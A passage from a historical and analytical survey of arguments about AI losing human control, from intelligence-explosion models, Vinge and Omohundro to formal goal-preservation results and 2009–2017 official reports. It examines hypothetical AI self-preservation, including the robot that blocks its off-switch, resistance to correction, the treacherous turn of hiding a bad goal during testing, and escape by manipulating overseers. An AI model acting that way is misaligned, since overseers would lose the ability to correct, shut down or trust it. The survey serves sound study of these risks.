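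Bottlenecks are a separate objection, because they would slow progress even if ideas were plentiful. If nine-tenths of a process becomes a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths further cannot make the whole more than ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be experiments that need scarce computing power, or the construction of chip factories and power stations. In the extreme case, where every improvement needs a fixed number of experiments and the hardware can run only a limited number a year, r falls to 0.

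*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers an equation for technology in general that includes both objections. If one applies it to AI, assuming that the supply of thinking grows in step with ability while physical inputs stay fixed, the exponent becomes

r = 1 + γλ − β

where γ is the share of research effort that comes from thinking, λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling times shrink, as an explosion requires, only if γλ is greater than β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests 0.7 for γ, from the share of research budgets that pays for labour. If λ were 0.5, r would be 1.15 with a β of 0.2 and 0.85 with a β of 0.5. Fairly small disagreements about research therefore put people on opposite sides of the line.

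This formula also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing equipment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how far it can, using data on AI developers. In its main model, thinking and computing power substitute for each other well, so an explosion would not need more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two hardly substitute at all. The answer depends almost entirely on whether progress requires full-scale experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a related bottleneck, the research tasks that only humans can do. AI that merely gets cheaper adds more workers on the other tasks, and these help less and less if the human tasks limit overall progress.

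Believers reply that researchers find ways round bottlenecks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months and that experiments are expensive, but think that workarounds are possible and that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some possible workarounds, such as extrapolating better from small experiments and finding improvements that need no experiments. It also gives a reason to distrust existing estimates of the returns to AI research, which come from years when computing power was growing rapidly and so may count gains from more chips as gains from better ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that progress on tasks with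 automatically checkable answers, such as coding, need not carry over to the rest of research.

Theory does not settle the value of r, and the speed-ups researchers measured in AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence than any of these models. Eth and Davidson recommend having robust safeguards in place before automating AI research, which would be sensible even if the chance of an explosion were quite small.

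### Vinge's doubts about confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought Good's idea to a space agency. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, addressed a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993, and NASA printed the paper in the proceedings. His "singularity" is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not in the twentieth century. Vinge's window is still open.)

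Vinge quoted in full Good's condition that the machine be docile, and thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use such machines safely by confining them physically or building in rules, and then examining what they produced. Vinge doubted both methods.

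Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

Vinge's thought experiment depends on the prisoner wanting to leave and knowing enough about the masters to manipulate them. Thinking faster does not by itself provide that information, and the masters can ignore the prisoner's advice. But then they have little reason to keep an expensive prisoner. Confinement is safest when nobody acts on the machine's output, but people build the machine to act on that output. The thought experiment illustrates this trade-off, though it doesn't prove that every form of confinement fails.

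Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Asimov's laws, on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour more dangerous machines. He also claimed that even if every government understood and feared the threat, progress would continue, because a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This repeats Butler's argument about competition, and Vinge asserted it more than he argued for it. He did not consider whether frightened governments might enforce a ban on each other.

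Vinge was less certain about the singularity. He described a future in which people fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so performance levels off and, in the model's terms, r is too low for a runaway to start.

### Omohundro's argument about goals

Neither Good nor Vinge had explained why a machine would oppose its makers unless someone had given it a reason to. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to show that almost any goal would give it one. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These drives are instrumental goals, like the coffee-fetching machine's goal of staying in operation, and not feelings.

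In a talk in Memphis that March, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). The robot has a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if a careless change turned it into a checkers player, it would win fewer games of chess, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. More computing power and energy would help it too, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from.

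Simple arithmetic shows why the robot would resist being switched off. Suppose it expects to win ten games a day for another thousand days, or 10,000 games, but calculates a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. Its expected total is then about 5,000. If it spends today finding a way to block the switch instead of playing, it loses ten wins but preserves nearly 5,000 expected wins. A robot whose goal was to win one game and then stop would gain almost nothing by doing this, so the argument is strongest for open-ended goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, said his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the reasoning, though audience members at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

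Omohundro expected barriers to self-modification to fail. If an operating system keeps the robot from changing its own code, and changing the code would help it win, the robot will look for a way around the barrier. It might build a second program that does the forbidden calculations. He allowed three exceptions to his claim that systems would protect their goals. A system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, it might delete parts of a very long goal to save memory, or it might adopt a desire for revenge and make it known to deter attackers.

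To show that this applies beyond chess robots, Omohundro drew on economics. A "utility function" gives every outcome a number, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An agent that does not behave like this can waste resources and gain nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, burning petrol. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would find and remove such flaws in itself, and so become steadily more like the rational agent described in economics.

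Critics reply that real systems need not pursue goals so consistently. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program searches only among legal moves and that its goal has no meaning outside them. Disabling the operator is not a legal move, however much computing power the program gets. This is correct and defeats Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is much less reassuring about an AI agent that can run commands and edit files, because interfering with its own shutdown may be among its available actions.

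The economic argument also doesn't establish on its own that a system would resist being switched off. A system that always ranks "do what the operator last said" above everything else is consistent, and it lets the operator switch it off. Consistency rules out circular preferences but doesn't determine what a system prefers. To conclude that a system would resist, one must also assume that it cares more about long-term results in the world than about obeying. Large language models do not obviously fit that description. Training first teaches them to continue text, and then adjusts their behaviour towards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests, without anyone writing down a utility function.

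Omohundro would reply that systems face pressure to become consistent, because competitors exploit an inconsistent agent and a system that examines itself has a reason to repair its inconsistencies. The second reason is partly circular, since a system must already care about its goals to see an inconsistency as a fault. A better reply is that developers create the pressure themselves. Customers pay for agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and training that rewards finishing may teach a system to treat an interruption as an obstacle. To cause trouble, the system only has to stay consistent for as long as the task lasts.

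*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, distinguishes the claim that a generic AI design could develop these drives from the claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in the paper for the first. That evidence justifies testing systems for such behaviour and designing against it, which is roughly what Omohundro asked for, but it is not enough to estimate the likelihood of losing control, because how often the drives appear depends on how developers train their systems and how well the countermeasures work.

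## Whether a system that rewrites itself keeps its goals: formal results, 2003–2021

Good's docile machine stays safe only if it remains docile through every redesign. Omohundro had argued that a machine would protect its goals when it altered its own code, but neither he nor Good proved this. Between 2003 and 2021, theorists proved several results about idealised machines simple enough to reason about exactly.

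A machine that requires a proof before each change will not abandon its goal by mistake, but it misses many good changes and can't fully verify a successor as strong as itself. A machine that judges changes by its current goal has no reason to alter that goal, and for the same reason it resists people who want to correct it. No automated check can sort every possible program into harmful and harmless.

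### Proof before every change

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts. One part works on whatever task the machine has. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards:

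u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here E is the expected value, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime. The searcher goes through possible replacement programs until it finds one with a proof that switching to it now would give more utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then switches. The replacement may differ from the current code in any respect, and may even lack a proof searcher.

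Schmidhuber's central theorem rules out such a machine taking the first small improvement it finds and missing a bigger one. Before it switches to new code, the machine must prove that switching now is better than leaving its code alone, which includes continuing to search for a better improvement that it might find later.

The machine also judges any change to its goal by its current goal. If Omohundro's chess robot were built this way, it would take up checkers only after proving that doing so would win it more chess games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber drawing this conclusion and proves a similar result for agents that calculate expected utility without searching for proofs.

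The guarantee covers only the goal as the designers wrote it. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11". A machine that gained control of whatever produces that input could collect the reward without doing its job, and all its proofs would still be correct. Schmidhuber also notes that the total reward takes into account actions that extend the machine's life. A Gödel machine that works exactly as designed may therefore be able to prove that it should avoid being switched off.

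Its other weakness is caution. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some improvements, even with unlimited computing power, because it cannot prove their benefit. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who argued that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems too hasty, because engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that such a machine misses infinitely many real improvements. Vinge's point about competition also applies here, since tests are usually quicker than proofs.

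### Trusting a successor as strong as oneself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, and Marcello Herreshoff found a further difficulty with proofs. They studied machines that approve the construction of very similar machines, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose a machine takes only actions that it has proved safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. If the successor is smarter, the machine can't check its actions one by one, because it can't predict them. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only after proving that an action is safe, and whatever the axioms prove is true. But the machine cannot prove that whatever its axioms prove is true.

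The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write T for a system of axioms and rules of proof, and φ for any statement:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove that its proof of a particular statement would be correct only when, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, it "already knows the answer".

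Löb's theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. This means "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

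A machine can still approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", let T₂ be T₁ plus "whatever T₁ proves is true", and so on. A machine that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. Each generation loses an axiom, so a line of machines that starts with T₅₀ has none of the added axioms left after 50 successions. The later machines might be much faster, but they could prove less and less about their own successors.

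Theorists have found partial remedies. A system can prove parts of itself consistent. The standard axioms of set theory, for instance, prove the consistency of any finite subset of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules about what an agent may believe about its own beliefs, so that Löb's argument no longer works. A more natural remedy is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

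The Löbian obstacle thus keeps a machine from being certain about its successor, but does much less to keep it from accepting one. Mathematicians can't prove their own axioms consistent either, and they still train students. However, a machine that accepts each successor on 99% confidence takes a small risk every time, and the risks add up.

### Which agents would change their own goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded that whether a machine has any reason to change its goal depends on how it calculates the value of the future. They imagined a chess agent that enters its moves through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives everything the maximum score.

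They compared three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent values each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. A "realistic" agent values the whole future by its present goal and recognizes that changing its code will change what it does. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present goal, but predicts the future as if changing its code would not change what it does.

If u₁ is the agent's goal at the first step, u₂ its goal at the second, and so on, the hedonistic agent maximises

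E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

and the realistic agent maximises

E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

where h₁, h₂ and so on record what has happened in the world up to each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The hedonistic agent can push its sum to the maximum by making every later goal equal to 1, whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent can't gain this way, because u₁ appears in every term.

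To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The agent would earn an average of 0.6 per step if it kept its goal. If it changed its goal, it would play so carelessly that its moves would earn only 0.1 per step by the original goal.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
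| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. At worst, it then does nothing except prevent anyone from changing the goal back, and people might find the agent hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, so it may do either. Everitt and colleagues proved that every best plan for a realistic agent leaves its goal alone, apart from harmless changes such as faster code that does the same thing. The earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* also had to assume that an agent modifies itself only for a definite gain.

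This supports Omohundro's claim that machines would protect their goals, but only for machines that foresee the effects of a change and judge those effects by their present goal. The proof also assumes perfect rationality and exact knowledge of what each modification would do. It does not rule out another way to cheat, in which the agent keeps its goal but tampers with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, making the agent's behaviour useless.

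The last entry in the table matters most for control. If the designers specified the original goal wrongly and try to fix it, the realistic agent will resist, because the fix is a loss by its present goal. If they meant the goal to develop as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. In principle, designers could avoid this with a goal that includes accepting corrections, but they would have to get that goal right at the first attempt. A proof that an agent will keep its goal therefore doesn't show that the goal can be corrected, and it is reassuring only if the goal is a good one.

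### The halting problem and harmful programs

People could inspect each new version of a machine before letting it run, instead of relying on the machine's own judgement of its changes. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no inspection procedure can work for every program.

Their proof uses a result of Turing's from the 1930s. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on for ever. Turing proved that no general procedure can answer this correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harm would be such a procedure:

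1. Suppose a procedure always answers correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Running T does no harm by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and otherwise it never gets that far.
5. The procedure's answer about harm therefore also settles whether T stops. Turing proved that nothing can settle this for every T and I, so the procedure can't exist.

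The proof does not depend on intelligence. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine could run any program, and they conclude that no procedure can guarantee its containment.

The paper attracted a good deal of press coverage, and within weeks the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers deal with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can write programs in a form they know how to check, and could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary code.

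Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that formal checking works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but assert, without proving it, that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty would need an unrestricted programming language and the whole state of the world as its input. CSER replies that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER is right about the theorem. But developers let AI agents write and run code because this makes them useful, and the restriction CSER proposes would take away some of that usefulness.

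The theorem rules out a procedure that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one, but it allows one that rejects whatever it can't verify. Such a procedure never approves a harmful program, though it also rejects many harmless ones. Wrongly approving a program is dangerous, while wrongly rejecting one only costs money, so the practical question is how much usefulness developers are willing to give up.

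Accepting a few errors does not entirely solve the problem. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But Moser and colleagues prove, for a closely related task, that even a check that uses randomness can't keep its chance of error at or below a third for every program. A check can have a low error rate only on average over some range of programs, and that range may not include a program designed to fool it. Their proof constructs such a program, which runs the check on itself and then behaves well if the check rejects it and badly if the check approves it.

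Melo, Máximo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), propose starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also describe a filter that replaces any output a judging program rejects with a harmless one. The filter works only as well as that program, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm in general.

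Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one version of a system gives no assurance about the next. No algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion goes too far, much as the one about superintelligence does, because designers could build a particular system that accepts only changes accompanied by a proof of safety, as the Gödel machine does for utility. Such a system would again miss some improvements.

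### Fifty generations of small risks

If certainty is out of reach, each new version brings some chance of error. Suppose that in every generation there is a 1% chance of a departure from the intended goals that nobody notices. The chance of at least one departure in n generations is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 39% for 50 generations. If the developers add checks that catch and repair nine departures in ten, the chance per generation falls to 0.1%, and the chance over 50 generations to about 5%.

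The calculation assumes that the chance is the same in each generation, that the generations are independent, and that a departure that gets past the checks counts even if someone repairs it later. The independence assumption greatly affects the result. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether the developers' method works at all, the method either works or fails for the whole series, and the chance over 50 generations is still 1%. If no series could contain more than one departure, the chance would be 50%.

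Checks may also weaken as systems grow more capable. If the share of departures that the checks repair falls steadily from nine in ten in the first generation to none in the fiftieth, the overall chance that at least one goes unrepaired is about 24%. That chance could be higher still if a faulty version helps check its successor, since a single miss might then disable every later check.

The 1% figure is invented, most departures might be trivial, and even a serious one would not by itself be a loss of control. But the example shows how quickly a risk that looks tolerable once can grow with repetition, and how much the quality of the checks matters.

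Developers can limit the total chance of error by making the checks stricter with each change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests and sets a fixed error budget for the whole series of changes. With a budget of 5%, for example, developers might allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth change the allowance is only about 0.005%, so the tests need far more evidence just when the systems may be getting harder to test. The budget also covers only the measure that the tests use, which may not be what the developers care about.

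Moser and colleagues show how badly such a measure can mislead. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to meet a test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough at one more task but causes it to give up another altogether. After one update it scores 1 and can solve nine tasks. After five updates it scores 5 and can solve five. Each update raises the score and makes the program worse, although nobody designed it to cheat. The checks catch none of these losses, because the program was already too slow to score on the tasks it gave up. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal them.

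### Trained neural networks

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set in training. It has no axioms that describe its own code, and it acts without first finding a proof. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a language model from helping to train its successor, but the model also has nothing like the Gödel machine's guarantee.

The results of Everitt and colleagues also do not cover ordinary training. Their framework does not count a program that adjusts its behaviour by a fixed learning rule as modifying itself, and they leave aside changes that someone else makes to the agent. The theorem therefore does not establish that a network will keep its aims when developers retrain it, or that it would resist the retraining. Whether it would resist depends on whether training has produced something like a realistic agent with a goal of its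 own, which researchers have to determine by experiment.

The halting problem is less of a barrier to checking neural networks than the headlines of 2021 suggested. Melo and colleagues explain that a standard network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and always stops, so in principle an inspector could try every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A prompt of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different values, a number with 302 digits. Undecidability can return when developers run the network in a loop as an agent, unless they limit the number of steps.

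The remaining option is testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent from recent experiments, uses benchmark scores where Schmidhuber required proofs and keeps its underlying language model fixed, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). A better score is weaker evidence when a system can try many versions of itself. If 1,000 worthless versions each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is 62%. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes the general point that a gain on test data is not enough evidence of improvement unless the range of versions the system could reach stays limited relative to the amount of data.

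These theorems rule out a fully automatic check that is right about every system it might be given. They don't imply that self-improving networks will lose their intended goals or escape control, and Moser and colleagues stress that useful checks remain possible. The proofs don't cover checks that consult a person, so they don't rule out human oversight, but they also don't show that people could keep up with each new version.

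## Sceptical panels and official reports, 2009–2020

Few of the people who built AI systems took part in this work on proofs, and nobody formally asked them whether machines might escape human control until 2008. That year Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI told the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

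### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were working AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a car that drove itself across a desert. The list did not include Vinge, Omohundro or anyone else known mainly for predicting an intelligence explosion.

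After some months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, to agree on safety rules for the work. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the symbolism but said the parallel went no further. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly said their own progress was a little disappointing.

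One of the panel's three subgroups considered control. It expressed "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to draw attention back to problems people could already work on.

The interim report barely explains why the panel thought the outcomes unlikely. The closest it comes to a reason is the field's slow pace, which bears more on when a danger might arrive than on whether it would. Some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its possible forms and find out how likely each was. That request was sensible but hard to square with the plan to reassure the public, since the panel was judging something it thought nobody had yet defined properly. The group agreed on a more practical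 request, for better methods of understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex systems.

The subgroup on shorter-term problems came closer to passive loss of control. It asked for machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and for smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. It also imagined malicious software that would learn about people over a long period and then act against them in secret. (The third subgroup dealt with ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.)

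### What changed some minds

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI and struck its members as alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz's view had also shifted a little. His *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which grew out of the AAAI panel, planned a century of periodic studies and listed loss of control among the topics. In January 2015, he told the BBC that he did not expect loss of control to happen.

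The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The book combines Good's intelligence explosion with Omohundro's instrumental goals, and adds two ideas that later appeared in official documents. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone will not make a system kind. The "treacherous turn" is the possibility that a system with a bad goal will behave well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would get it corrected, and stop once it is strong enough to resist correction. A long record of good behaviour in testing might therefore reveal very little about the system's goal.

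How little depends on how well the system hides. Suppose that, before any tests, developers give a 10% chance to a system having a bad goal, and that a good system passes every test. If a bad one also passes every test, then after 300 passes the chance is still 10%. But if a bad one gives itself away in just 1% of tests, it would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time, and the chance of a bad goal falls to

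0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

So the argument holds only if the concealment is almost perfect from the start, but a system still learning to deceive would presumably be bad at it for a while. Bostrom had no experiments to settle this, because no system in 2014 could have planned such a deception.

The book reached a wide public, but a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 probably did more to make the subject respectable among researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited academics and people from industry. The mild open letter that followed praised AI's potential benefits, called for research on avoiding the pitfalls, and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". An accompanying research agenda divided the technical work into four problems. Verification concerns whether a system meets its specification. Validity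 concerns whether the specification is what people want, which was Wiener's worry about the missile machine. Security concerns tampering by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system after it starts running.

Horvitz and Selman signed the letter, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, who gave $10 million for research. People who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen could still sign, because the four problems also arise in driverless cars.

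### The White House: little impact on current policy

Reports published in Washington and London on 12 October 2016 were similarly cautious. The American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy. It described Good's argument fairly, including the possibility that people would lose control of their destiny or die out, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

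The council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with experts in industry that general AI, able to match a person at every mental task, was at least decades away. Second, it thought the right policies for the near to medium term would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it considered the best preparation to be work on present-day security, privacy and safety, together with some research on the longer term.

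The second reason is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. It was close to true in 2016, when nobody needed a plan to contain any existing system. But as systems improve, the two cases call for different policies. A government that took the fears seriously would eventually want tests for hidden goals, a way to shut systems down across several countries and perhaps an agreement with rivals not to race, none of which privacy rules or driverless car standards provide.

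The council did ask for a warning system, in which officials would watch for milestones on the way to general AI, at home and abroad, and companies would tell the government when one was near. Researchers at its workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone: a system that handles broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the housework a person can; a single method that replaces several specialised ones; and progress on particular technical problems, above all "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and then needs much less training to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The council did not say what the government should do when a milestone was reached.

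President Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview, calling general AI "a reasonably long way away" but seeing "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it was approaching. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies AI risk, quoted the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The council was more confident about timing than its evidence allowed. The covering letter said general AI was very unlikely within 20 years, or before about 2036. Yet the report cited a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 50% chance of it by 2040. Those researchers could agree with the letter only if they expected most of that probability to fall in the four years before 2040. The report also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better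 than a coin toss.

Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the council's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He thought AI was more comparable to the first life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and did not want to alarm people, though he offered no evidence about their motives.

The council was much more concerned about safety in the ordinary sense. It wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that people could control it. It also quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the council's workshops and now runs the AI company Anthropic. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.

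The companion research plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from the federal computing research programme NITRD, went further. In a single paragraph, it said that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement" and called for research on ways to confine systems during evaluation, on monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended, and on values that provably survive self-modification. Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky had worked on the last of these problems. The government's research priorities now included a concern that was supposed to have little effect on policy.

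### Westminster: too soon to regulate

British MPs began their inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quoted a warning from Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. They noted that general AI did not exist and that experts disagreed about whether or when it would. According to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*.

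The MPs were more interested in whether anyone could check what these systems would do. The government's innovation agency told them that "no clear paths exist" for verifying autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, said traditional software verification could not be extended to such systems. Ten years later, Gumbau Mezquita stated a similar objection as a theorem.

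The committee also reported work on a "kill switch" by Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and researchers at Oxford. The researchers showed that some learning methods give an agent no reason to avoid interruption, because they estimate the value of each action as if no interruption will follow. They also showed that other methods can be adjusted to do the same. Their work was one of the first technical answers to the incentive Omohundro had described.

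The committee thought it "too soon" to regulate the whole sector, partly because witnesses feared that early rules would stifle the technology. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, with a remit that included "any regulation required on limits to its progression". This proposal was bolder than anything in the White House report. The government instead set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, and no national strategy mentioned the long-term risk until 2021.

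### JASON: at best uninformed

The bluntest dismissal came in January 2017 from JASON, an independent group of scientists that has long advised the American defence department. The department had asked whether there was real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do as intended. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reported that the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

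JASON was a little unfair to its opponents. It described the Puerto Rico letter as a warning of dire consequences, but the lines it quoted, about the end of the human race and "our biggest existential threat", came from interviews with Hawking and Musk, and the letter contains nothing like them.

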